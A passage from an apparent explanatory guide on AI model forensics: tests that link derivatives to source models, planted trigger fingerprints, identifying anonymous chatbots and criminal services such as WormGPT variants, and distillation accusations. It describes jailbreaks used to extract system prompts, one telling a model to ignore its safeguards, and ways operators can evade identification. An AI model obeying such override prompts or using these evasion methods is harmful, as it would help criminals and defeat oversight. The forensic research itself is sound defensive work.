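The second version needs much less text but more computing. The developer takes a copy of the source model saved near the end of training and repeats the last part of training several times, with the examples in a different order each time. If the suspect text came from the source model, it should be more likely under the original than under these retrained copies. With tiny models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens (a few paragraphs) were enough for an approximate p-value below 0.001.

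With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but the results varied widely, with a quarter of the trials above 0.06. Having only two comparison models made the results less stable. Fine-tuning also weakens this version of the test quickly. In the small models, it stopped working after fine-tuning on about 1 per cent as many documents as the source was originally trained on.

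| Version of the test | Needed from the source's developer | Needed from the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with probabilities | Training examples and their order | The probability of chosen texts |
| Queries with text only | Training examples and their order | Millions of very short answers |
| Phrase matching | A searchable index of the training data, with its order | Millions of tokens of its writing |
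| Retraining | A late saved copy, the remaining training data and computing power | A few hundred tokens or more, from a model with little fine-tuning |

### Inherited wrong answers

*Stemma* relies on distinctive errors, as scholars do when comparing manuscripts, and needs neither the training data nor its order. It collects these errors with multiple-choice questions. An open question can have thousands of differently worded answers, and a new system prompt may change the wording completely. When there are only four options, a model can change its tone and still choose the same wrong one.

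To build a fingerprint of a source model, *Stemma* takes 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public test of general and academic knowledge. It puts each question to the model four times, moving the options round so that each appears once under every letter. This reveals whether the model prefers a particular answer or just the letter B. A question stays in the pool if it passes four checks:

- the source model's most frequent choice is wrong
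- the model makes that choice in more than half of the four arrangements
- on average, the model finds that choice at least as likely as the best alternative
- an unrelated model makes the same choice less than half the time

*Stemma* then ranks the remaining questions. A question scores higher if the source model strongly prefers its wrong answer, because fine-tuning could easily change an answer the model was almost undecided about. It scores lower if the unrelated model often gives the same wrong answer. The 40 highest-scoring questions form the fingerprint.

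The suspect model answers these 40 questions in all four arrangements, which gives 160 answers. Its score is the share of answers that match the source's wrong choices, and an answer without a recognisable choice counts as a mismatch. *Stemma* needs the source model's token probabilities for the alternatives, but only text from the suspect.

An example with Alibaba's Qwen models shows the effect of choosing the questions. On 40 random questions, a tuned version of Qwen 2.5 7B made the same choice as its parent 32 times, and the separately developed Qwen3 1.7B did so 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the tuned version matched the parent 39 times and Qwen3 1.7B matched it 10 times. Random guessing among four options would give 10 matches on average.

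The main experiment covered 56 public models in seven families. *Stemma* built fingerprints for 14 source models and compared each with the other 55, giving 770 pairs. Of these, 98 were related and 672 were not.

| How the 40 questions were chosen | AUC | True positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.751 | 14.3% |
| At random from those the source got wrong | 0.844 | 43.9% |
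| At random from those that passed all the checks | 0.948 | 67.4% |
| By rank | 0.967 | 87.8% |

At the strictest setting, *Stemma* recognised 86 of the 98 related pairs and wrongly matched at most six of the 672 unrelated ones. The threshold was worked out from these same pairs, and a new collection of models might need a different one. The 770 pairs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they reuse the same 56 models.

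Changing how a model is deployed made little difference to recognition. In a second experiment, the researchers added system prompts, role-play instructions, retrieved documents and other settings to seven of the models. The AUC was 0.995, and *Stemma* recognised 93.5 per cent of the related pairs at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. This set was probably easier than the first, since every variant used an original model's unaltered weights. The result is still encouraging for a case like NightDesk, where a hidden system prompt may change how the chatbot talks.

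The benchmark includes six models described as distilled, but all of them started from the weights of a family member and were then trained on another model's answers. *Stemma* counted them as relatives of the model that supplied the weights. The results therefore don't show that *Stemma* can recognise a model that learned only from another model's answers.

*Stemma* also works only with models that can answer multiple-choice questions reliably. Its true positive rate at the same strict setting fell to 71.4 and 58.2 per cent with two sets of common-sense questions instead of MMLU. Because MMLU is public, a developer could also retrain a model on its questions to hide the model's origin.

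### Comparing the tests

*Stemma* includes a comparison with Nikolić and colleagues' test on the same 770 pairs. The outcome depended heavily on how the prompts were formatted. A base model continues the text it is given, while a chat model is designed to receive text inside a template that marks it as a user's message. Some templates also add a default system prompt. In the main experiment, each model received prompts in its recommended format, so a base model and its chat version often received different text. In a second run, every model received plain text.

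| Test and prompt format | AUC | True positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues, recommended formats | 0.556 | 19.4% |
| Nikolić and colleagues, plain text for all | 0.988 | 81.6% |
| *Stemma*, recommended formats | 0.967 | 87.8% |
| *Stemma*, plain text for all | 0.965 | 89.8% |

An AUC of 0.556 is little better than guessing, which suggests that the precision and recall in the original study won't carry over to chatbots whose prompt format an investigator can't control. The AUC of 0.988 shows that the similarity between parent and child remains when both are given the same text. It is even higher than *Stemma*'s AUC, though *Stemma* recognises more derivatives when false accusations have to be rare.

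The mismatch between formats is only part of the explanation. When the source was a chat model, most suspects also used chat templates, yet Nikolić and colleagues' test had an AUC of only 0.722, against 0.991 with plain text. An unfinished sentence is an odd message to send to a chatbot, so many models probably respond with a stock opening, whose first token gives little information about their ancestry.

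This matters most for services like NightDesk, which wrap every message in a format that the user can't change. An investigator who has downloaded a model can send it plain text instead, but can usually compare the weights too.

The comparison comes from *Stemma* itself, and two choices in its design probably favoured *Stemma*'s method. First, it used only the raw agreement between source and suspect and left out the control models, which are central to the original test. Suppose a chat format lowers Corvid's agreement with Tarn to 25 per cent and with every unrelated model to 15 per cent. Control models would show that Corvid still agrees more with Tarn than with unrelated models, but a ranking by raw agreement would place Corvid and Tarn below two unrelated models that happen to agree on 35 per cent of prompts. Second, *Stemma* tries six question formats on each model beforehand and keeps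 the one that works best, while the other tests had no comparable adjustment. The 0.556 is therefore a reason for caution about prompt formats, but a poor estimate of how well the full test would do.

*Stemma* could also mistake shared training data for inheritance, if an error in the data taught two separately trained models the same wrong answer. Its unrelated comparison model would remove errors common to most models, but not necessarily errors specific to one dataset. Three of the benchmark's seven families are Qwen models, whose similar designs and training methods make them harder to tell apart than models from different companies, but no two models in the benchmark were trained separately on nearly identical data. Running *Stemma* on the two Pythia 1.4B models, which were, would be a useful check if models of that size can answer the questions reliably.

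The comparison doesn't include the palimpsest test. Of the five model makers in *Stemma*'s benchmark, Kuditipudi and colleagues had a training order only for the maker of OLMo. So outsiders can use this test least often, although it gives the best protection against false matches.

*SetPrint*, another of the newer methods, may be more accurate than *Stemma*. It makes small changes to a prompt and records how each model's answer shifts. It then subtracts each model's average shift and checks whether the same change affects both models in the same way. *SetPrint* reports better results than other methods that need no additional training, but on a different benchmark, LeaFBench, so its scores can't be compared with *Stemma*'s.

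### Marks planted before release

These tests all rely on patterns that arise in ordinary training. A developer who plans ahead can instead plant a mark in the model. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) describes the simplest kind, in which the developer fine-tunes the model to give a fixed answer to a secret trigger. The developer can then check a suspected derivative by sending it the trigger and seeing whether the reply begins with that answer.

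Suppose Tarn's developer trains it to answer a meaningless string of syllables with a sentence about a closed harbour. If Corvid gives the same answer, shared web data can't easily explain it, because the pair never appeared on the web. That makes a planted mark much better than ordinary resemblance at ruling out independent training, as long as the trigger stays secret, because later models could learn the pair if somebody posted it online.

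The developer has to plant the mark before releasing the model, so copies already downloaded will never have it. Both *Stemma* and Kuditipudi and colleagues prefer methods that don't require such a mark. The mark also can't be checked from screenshots, because someone has to send the model the trigger. A company that supplies its model to a few customers could plant a different mark in each copy, which would show whose copy had leaked.

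The main weakness is that later changes to the model can erase the mark. According to *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation, merging or a new system prompt can weaken many existing marks. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) adds that checking for an exact reply is fragile because a small change in deployment can alter that reply. Many triggers also have odd wording, which makes them easier to notice and block.

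Several newer designs spread the mark over many ordinary answers. One approach creates a statistical watermark by training the model to slightly favour certain words or patterns. Suppose unmarked models use a pattern in 50 per cent of sentences and a derivative, after fine-tuning, still uses it in 53 per cent. In 100 sentences, that difference can't be distinguished from chance (*z* = 0.6). In 10,000, *z* is 6, a result chance alone would very rarely produce. A weakened mark can therefore still be useful if the investigator can collect enough answers.

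Spreading the mark doesn't guarantee that it survives. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning often destroyed watermarks that a base model had learned. Marking can also make a model's answers worse. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* examined a recent method that marks answers on one chosen subject, and found that the original evaluation had understated how much worse the model's longer answers on that subject became.

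*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) puts the mark in how sentences organise their meaning, again within one subject area. A secret set of templates determines how the parts of a statement relate to each other, and the test checks many answers for these structures. The mark should therefore depend less on exact wording. It can also pass into a "student" model trained on the marked model's answers. One student exceeded the detection threshold when only 5 per cent of its training data came from the marked subject.

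Because marks can disappear, failing to find one is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose a trigger survives in 40 per cent of derivatives, and one unrelated model in a million gives the secret reply by chance. If Corvid gives the reply, the likelihood ratio in favour of descent is 0.4 / 0.000001, or 400,000. If it doesn't, the ratio is about 0.6, which lowers the odds of descent by only about 40 per cent.

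## How are anonymous or renamed chatbots linked to a model and an operator?

NightDesk, the chatbot on a messaging app, doesn't reveal which model it uses or who runs it. An investigator may want to know which base model it uses, whether another chatbot uses the same model and system prompt, and who operates it. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Thousands of unconnected operators may use the same popular model, two of them may have copied the same system prompt from a forum, and one operator may sell several chatbots that run on different models.

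NightDesk may be an existing model that its operator renamed, in which case there would be no derivative to test for descent. The first task is therefore to try to identify it among the models already available.

### Questions that give a model away

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found in *LLMmap* that asking a chatbot what it is gives unreliable answers. Only a few of the models they tested could give their own name, and an operator can put a false one in the system prompt. Some models also gave a wrong name without being told to. OpenChat 3.5 identified itself as ChatGPT, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named Google's laboratory DeepMind. This usually happens because developers have trained a model on another model's answers.

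The researchers' tool, LLMmap, sends a chatbot eight questions and passes the answers to a classifier. A good question gets different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model in different deployments. The researchers express this as two averages:

difference between models = E[*d*(*a*(*q*), *b*(*q*))]

difference within a model = E[*d*(*a*ₛ(*q*), *a*ₜ(*q*))]

Here *q* is the question, *a* and *b* are two models, *s* and *t* are two deployment settings, *d* measures how much two answers differ, and E is the average. The first value should be high and the second low. Asking for a chatbot's name gives a high second value, because a system prompt easily changes the answer. Questions that models refuse to answer give a lower one, since many models refuse in characteristic wording whatever the system prompt. Even an invented answer about the size of the training data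 is useful if the model always invents the same one.

Pasquini and colleagues chose the eight questions from a pool of about 50. They trained the classifier on 42 models, each in 75 deployments with different system prompts and settings, then tested it on settings not used in training. It identified the correct model 95 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of the time with only the first three questions.

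This classifier always names one of its 42 models, even if the chatbot runs on something else. A second version turns the answers into a numerical signature and finds the closest match in a database, so users can add new models without retraining the tool. It was 91 per cent accurate for models it was trained on, and 81 per cent accurate for models that were left out of training and only had their signatures added to the database. To detect models that aren't in the database, the researchers added a check on whether any signature is close enough, which was right about 82 per cent of the time.

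LLMmap can also mistake a model for a close relative. Its accuracy for Meta's Llama 3 70B was only about 85 per cent, mainly because the classifier confused it with models such as Smaug, another company's fine-tune of it. If NightDesk runs Tarn-Free, LLMmap may well identify the model as Tarn, and an investigator should take that result to mean Tarn or a model derived from it.

An operator who knows the questions can interfere with identification. When the researchers intercepted answers that named a model or contained a refusal and replaced them with another model's answers, accuracy fell by more than half. Using questions that avoided both kinds of answer restored accuracy to about its original level.

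*Invisible Traces* (2025) uses LLMmap's questions as one part of a hybrid method. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, object that such questions look odd, so a person monitoring the chatbot could notice them and take evasive action. LLMmap also worked with randomly chosen everyday requests, but it needed more of them.

### Naming a model from ordinary conversation

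White and colleagues therefore used only ordinary conversation. They had a small Qwen model, which they call the detective, talk to chatbots they had set up themselves. Each chatbot combined one of six base models with one of 40 system prompts. Twenty of the prompts described different manners, such as concise, empathetic or formal, and the other twenty were shortened or reworded versions of five of these. The conversations covered 70 topics, mostly customer support, negotiation and personal matters. This produced 240,000 transcripts for which the researchers knew both the model and the prompt.

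The classifier that names the base model counts words and short sequences of characters, giving more weight to those that appear in few conversations. It also measures style, such as how often the chatbot uses each punctuation mark and how long its replies are. A regression then learns which features indicate which model. After a few turns of conversation, the classifier was right 98 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. It even distinguished two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss with 95 per cent accuracy.

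The same approach works less well for system prompts. Given two candidates, a classifier picked the right one 91 per cent of the time on average, but with many candidates its accuracy was just over 63 per cent. It could tell a prompt from a short summary of it almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell below 80 per cent when it had to tell a prompt from a paraphrase. The method also needs about 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and prompt, while an operator can rewrite a prompt in minutes.

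Naming one of a few known models is easier because the classifier has been trained on examples of every possible answer. It only has to find the best fit, so any consistent habit helps, even one that nobody could have predicted. If nobody has seen NightDesk's system prompt before, there are no such examples, and the investigator must judge whether two conversations differ more than two conversations with the same chatbot normally would. That requires a general sense of how much chatbots vary. LLMmap's fall from 95 to 81 per cent gives some idea of how much harder the task is without examples.

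### Matching two chatbots with unknown prompts

For this harder task, White and colleagues trained a language model to estimate whether two conversations came from the same chatbot. The model's input is only the chatbot's side of both conversations, up to 512 tokens in total. They trained it on pairs of conversations from 15 system prompts and tested it on pairs from five others. The two conversations in each test pair had the same topic and the same base model, so the chatbots could differ only in their prompts.

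The AUC was 0.768, compared with 0.59 for counting the words the two conversations shared. When the researchers trained the matching model on three base models and tested it on the other three, the AUC was 0.75. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 98 per cent for naming base models, because the matching test used a different measure and deliberately removed the easiest clue, the difference in style between base models.

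Pooling five conversations from each chatbot raised the AUC to 0.83, and pooling 50 raised it to 0.943. A single comparison is right about 68 per cent of the time, so if errors were independent, a majority vote of 50 comparisons would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. At the thresholds that White and colleagues report, accuracy with 50 conversations is only about 84 per cent. Some pairs of prompts probably produce such similar behaviour that further conversations repeat the same mistake.

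| Conversations from each chatbot | AUC | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.768 | 36.7% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 0.943 | 76.1% | 7.3% |

Even the better of these error rates could produce mostly false links in a large search. Suppose an investigator has 50 conversations with each of 100 scam chatbots and compares every pair. If 50 of the 4,950 pairs share a configuration, the test would find about 38 of them and wrongly link about 358 others, so only about one link in ten would be correct.

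An appendix gives a true positive rate of 89.9 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent for 50 conversations. This can't come from the same test results as the table above, because a stricter threshold can't catch more matching pairs than a looser one. The table's less favourable figures fit the reported AUC better.

White and colleagues also checked how easily an operator could disguise a chatbot. Changing the topic, the punctuation or the randomness of the answers lowered the AUC by less than 0.03. Having another model rewrite every reply lowered it by 0.10, but pooling ten conversations brought it back to 0.94. The test therefore seems to rely more on what a chatbot talks about and offers to do than on its phrasing. These checks used only one target model, GPT-4.1 nano, on which the test already did better than average.

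### Trying it on airlines and scammers

The researchers then tested the method on chatbots they had not built. They held 50 conversations with each of five airlines' customer assistants, removed the airlines' names and replaced destinations and flight details. When they also left out the first turn, the AUC was 0.867, or 0.927 with pooling. These results are encouraging, but five assistants are a small sample, and the method may have matched conversations by recognising each airline's rules on baggage or refunds. Scam chatbots may have no comparable rules to recognise.

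The second set contained conversations between a simulated victim and suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. The researchers had 471 pairs of conversations from the same account, and reshuffled them to make 471 pairs from different accounts. The AUC was 0.96 with all messages included, but many accounts sent the same scripted messages every time. Without the repeated messages, it fell to 0.81, though the paper's introduction gives 0.87. Removing them makes the experiment stricter, but a real investigator should keep them, because a long opening message repeated word for word may be the best evidence.

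The labels in this experiment identify accounts but don't show which model or system prompt an account used, or whether a person typed some of the replies. A match could therefore reflect one scammer's habits as much as one chatbot's configuration.

White and colleagues treat a shared model and system prompt as a good proxy for a shared criminal organisation. This may hold when the prompt's author keeps it private. But two groups that bought or copied the same jailbreak prompt would look like one group, and a group might look like several if it rewrote its prompt every week.

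### What ran behind the criminal chatbots

In 2023, sellers on underground forums began advertising chatbots for writing malicious software and fraudulent emails. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) examined 14 such services and 198 publicly available projects from that year in *Malla*. They obtained working copies of nine of the services, two free and seven paid for. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, and other buyers complained about some of the same sellers. An investigator therefore can't assume from an advertisement alone that a model exists.

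| Service | Apparent base model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evil-GPT | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | Source code |
| WolfGPT | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | Source code |
| BadGPT | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Network traffic |
| XXXGPT | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | The page of the platform hosting it |
| EscapeGPT | Possibly GPT-3.5 | A model name in the network traffic |
| DarkGPT | Possibly Davinci-003 | A claim on its own chat page |
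| FreedomGPT | Possibly Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | A download link for the model it said it used |

Source code that calls a particular company's model is strong evidence that a chatbot uses that model, at least for the copy the researchers received. Lin and colleagues considered the evidence for the last three services inconclusive because the sellers ran their own servers. Such a server may forward a request labelled "GPT-3.5" to some other model, and the customer can't see where it goes.

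For those three services and 55 of the projects, the researchers used the chatbots' answers to infer the underlying model. They trained a classifier to choose among the six models that criminal services used most often. That is a reasonable starting point, but like the first version of LLMmap, the classifier can't identify a model that isn't on its list.

Unrelated sellers later reused the name WormGPT. According to *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), the original was based on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and shut down in August 2023. Simonovich, a researcher at the network security company Cato Networks, gained access to two newer chatbots called WormGPT. A seller using the name xzin0vich had advertised one in October 2024, and a seller using the name keanu had advertised the other in February 2025. Customers reached both through the messaging app Telegram.

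Simonovich used jailbreaks to make the chatbots describe themselves. Keanu's chatbot said it was powered by Grok, a commercial model from xAI, and revealed a system prompt telling it to ignore Grok's safeguards. Xzin0vich's chatbot revealed a prompt that mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and gave technical details that match Mixtral's design, such as sending each token through two of the model's specialised parts. Simonovich concludes that keanu's service used Grok's API and, "with high confidence", that xzin0vich's ran on Mixtral.

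Both conclusions are plausible, but they depend on the chatbots' descriptions of themselves, which Pasquini and colleagues found to be poor evidence. The system prompts are stronger evidence than the bare claims, because an operator has little reason to mention Mixtral in instructions for a different model. But a chatbot can output a false system prompt when pressed for one, and an operator can copy one written for another model. The technical details add little, because Mixtral's design is public and another model could have been trained on web pages that describe it. Simonovich also suggests that xzin0vich probably fine-tuned Mixtral on criminal material, but a jailbreak in the system prompt could explain the same behaviour.

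Comparing answers could have tested the Mixtral claim more directly. Anyone can download Mixtral, give it the leaked prompt, and check whether its answers to new questions resemble the chatbot's more than other models' answers do. For Grok, xAI's records could show whether an account had been sending that system prompt, and who had opened it.

Cato has a commercial interest in such findings, as the article recommends the company's products against the threats it describes. The news site CyberScoop also reported the identifications but attributed them to Simonovich, so its report isn't independent confirmation.

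Keanu's case also shows that matching conversations can mislead investigators when a system prompt changes. A few days after revealing its system prompt, the chatbot revealed a different one with added instructions to keep the prompt secret. An investigator comparing conversations from before and after the change might have concluded that they came from two services, although the seller and the Telegram chatbot were the same.

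### How Microsoft identified the people behind Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' access keys to create prohibited images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft knew which model had made the images, because they came from its own Azure OpenAI Service, which offered OpenAI's image generator DALL·E. But Microsoft couldn't tell from the model's behaviour who was responsible, since legitimate customers used it too. Each key identifies a customer's account, so the keys at first pointed to the customers they had been stolen from, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

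When Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, it knew them only by the websites and tools they used, according to CyberScoop. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes a program called de3u that let users request images. It sent the requests to a proxy, a server that added stolen keys to them and passed them on to Azure. The proxy then saved the images on a computer at an Amazon internet address. Each part of this system depended on a domain name, a code repository or a rented server, and the companies that provide these may hold records about their customers.

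The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. When the filings became public in January 2025, users of the group's communication channels began guessing who the ten defendants were. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reproduces posts that discuss the real name of a person called Fiz and link to a LinkedIn profile. Microsoft's lawyers also received emails from suspected members who blamed one another. Such tips can help an investigator decide where to look, but the senders had a reason to shift suspicion onto others.

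In February 2025, Microsoft named four people in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The complaint attributes the first identifications to "investigation and discovery", discovery being a legal procedure for obtaining evidence from others. It connects each person to things they allegedly controlled or could access. It links Fiz to the web page that distributed de3u, the repositories holding its code, and stolen keys. It links two others, known as Drago and Asakuri, to proxy domains, stolen credentials and their own versions of the proxy software. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

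These are a plaintiff's allegations, and some are hedged, such as where several defendants "appear" to live. Control of a repository connects a person to the software, but not necessarily to its use against Azure. For example, the fourth named defendant, cg-dot, kept a version of the proxy software built for Google's cloud service, and the complaint's first two claims, which concern unauthorised access to Azure, do not list him among those who gained it.

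Investigators can also act against a service's infrastructure without identifying the model it uses. In September 2025, Microsoft obtained a court order to seize 338 domains belonging to RaccoonO365, a service that sold kits for stealing passwords and had added an AI-powered product. Those domains would have been the same whichever model the service used.

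## How is it shown that a model was trained on another model's answers?

Account and server records can show that a company has been collecting another model's answers. Microsoft used similar records to find the people behind Storm-2139. Investigators depend on these records because distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers, leaves fewer traces in the finished model than copying weights does.

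Suppose Tarn's developer also sells access to a larger model, Tarn Max, whose weights it keeps private. Corvid's start-up could have collected a million answers from Tarn Max and trained its own model on them. No weights would have passed between the companies, so comparing weights would not reveal that this had happened.

Similar answers wouldn't prove distillation either. The web contains a lot of text written by chatbots, and any developer who trains on recent web pages trains on some of it. WildChat, the public collection mentioned earlier, consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so a developer could train on ChatGPT's answers without sending it a question. The start-up's training data could show whether distillation took place, but companies rarely publish their training data.

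### Four claims in one accusation

An accusation of distillation usually combines four claims:

1. Someone collected answers from the source model on a large scale.
2. That person was working for the accused developer.
3. The developer used the answers to train the suspect model.
4. The suspect model owes a particular capability to those answers.

The evidence can be strong for one claim and almost absent for another. Tarn Max's developer may need only the first two claims to show that the start-up broke the model's terms of service, but it needs all four to show that the start-up could not have built Corvid without Tarn Max.

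The accusation becomes less certain with each claim it depends on. Suppose an investigator considers the first claim 95 per cent likely, and the next three 90, 80 and 50 per cent likely, each assuming the claims before it are true. The probability that all four are true is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 34 per cent. The whole accusation is then probably false, even though the start-up very likely collected the answers.

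### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from its model Claude. It says they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts targeted | What pointed to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
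| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, images | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

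DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounts for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges.

The evidence for large-scale collection is a pattern across accounts. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is ordinary, but Anthropic saw variations of such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a typical account need not have looked unusual. The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests at coordinated times.

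Anthropic used internet addresses, infrastructure and request metadata (the information that accompanies a request) to identify the developers. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic doesn't explain which details matched an employee's public profile. A personal email address could be very strong evidence, but a common name or a city would be weak evidence.

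The totals also depend on how Anthropic separated the developers' requests from other people's. The developers reached Claude through resellers, and one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. The post doesn't describe how Anthropic told the two kinds of request apart.

The evidence that the answers went into training is indirect. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training a reasoning model. Anthropic also detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

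That quick switch suggests an organised effort to collect answers from the newest model. But ordinary customers also move to new models, some automatically, and Anthropic gives no comparable figure for them. If one in ten comparable customers switches that fast, the switch is at most ten times as likely under distillation as under ordinary use. A developer might also query a competitor's model just to compare it with its own. Thirteen million exchanges would be a lot for that purpose, so training seems the more likely explanation for MiniMax. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are much weaker evidence of training, judged by volume alone.

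None of these signals measures how much the answers improved the developers' models. Anthropic still concludes that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It also has a political interest, because it already supported restricting exports of advanced chips and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for doing so.

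Press summaries sometimes changed the accusation. Fortune (2026) reported an alleged violation of corporate law, but Anthropic alleged in its post violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

### Later accusations

In a letter dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. According to Reuters, the letter describes more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match. Anthropic attributes the campaign to operators "affiliated with" Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory, a phrase that could cover contractors as well as employees. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the prompts targeted software engineering and the ability to carry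 out tasks independently.

OpenAI had made similar claims about DeepSeek on 12 February, in a letter to the US House of Representatives' committee on competition with China. Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee gives the letter's title, which refers to "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". OpenAI wrote that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, including intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. It also wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to obtain American models' answers for distillation, according to a Reuters report in The News. Such code would be good evidence of what the employees intended, but it wouldn't show which answers were used to train a finished model.

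Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025. Mahmood mentions a DeepSeek paper that describes using external data to improve R1. Another model's answers are only one of many kinds of external data.

The US government made the same accusation in 2026. In April, a White House memo reported by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) described campaigns by foreign actors, in less detail than the companies had. The country's electronic intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies issued a fuller statement on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies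 claim that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

The advisory is unusually specific about training, connecting DeepSeek's campaigns to the R1 and V3 models. TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba are reportedly* adds Moonshot's Kimi-K2 and Kimi-K3 and MiniMax's M2. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also claim that Z.AI used answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop step-by-step reasoning. They dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of obtaining such data.

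Many of the signs that the agencies tell providers to look for concern how accounts behave, such as continuous use, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and coordinated activity across accounts. These point to automated collection, although a legitimate business that runs Claude around the clock would show some of them too.

The agencies go beyond this evidence when they infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development. Scale shows how much effort went into collecting answers. Five billion tokens would be only about 0.2 per cent of the 2,300 billion used to continue training one OLMo model in Kuditipudi and colleagues' study. But a small, well-chosen set can still matter a great deal if a developer uses it late in training, so the token count doesn't show whether distillation was central to the companies'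 development.

### Replies and what outsiders cannot check

The replies have mostly come from the Chinese government. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington called the April memo's claims "pure slander". After the September advisory, the embassy described the accusations as a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reported that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called them unfounded and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. These statements reject the accusations as a whole but don't address the accounts or metadata.

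DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's letter, and Alibaba did not immediately respond about Anthropic's letter. The lack of a reply on the day of publication does not mean that the companies admitted anything.

In September 2025, *Nature* reported DeepSeek's response to an earlier version of the charge. The company said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the model underlying R1 had been trained on web pages that included text from other AI models. If that is true, some of OpenAI's answers entered the training data, but DeepSeek did not necessarily collect them deliberately.

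*Nature* also quoted Lewis Tunstall, a researcher at Hugging Face, who said he couldn't be certain that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce its method suggested it worked well enough without them. This bears on the fourth claim, because if others can get similar results without OpenAI's answers, DeepSeek may have broken OpenAI's rules by collecting them, but they may not be what made R1 capable. His argument applies less well to later models, which DeepSeek and others built for different tasks.

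Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic says it published its account to make the evidence available, but the post contains its conclusions and one approximate prompt, with no logs. Readers can't count the accounts, see which metadata matched, or learn which companies confirmed the findings. The government's advisory carries additional authority, but it may rely partly on the same companies' records, in which case its agreement with Anthropic's post is weaker support than it appears. An independent auditor could compare the metadata with the employees' profiles without publishing personal details.

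Many of the accused companies publish their models' weights, however, so outsiders can look for evidence in the models themselves.

### Wrong names and watermarks

A model that calls itself by another model's name, as OpenChat 3.5 did with ChatGPT, may have learned the name from that model's answers. But it can also pick up the name from web pages that quote that model or from a public dataset of conversations.

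A model calling itself ChatGPT is only weak evidence that its developer collected ChatGPT's answers. If 60 per cent of models whose developers collected them sometimes used the wrong name, and 20 per cent of other models did too, the likelihood ratio would be only 3. A correct name is also weak evidence that the developer didn't collect the answers, because a developer can easily search the training data for "ChatGPT" and replace it.

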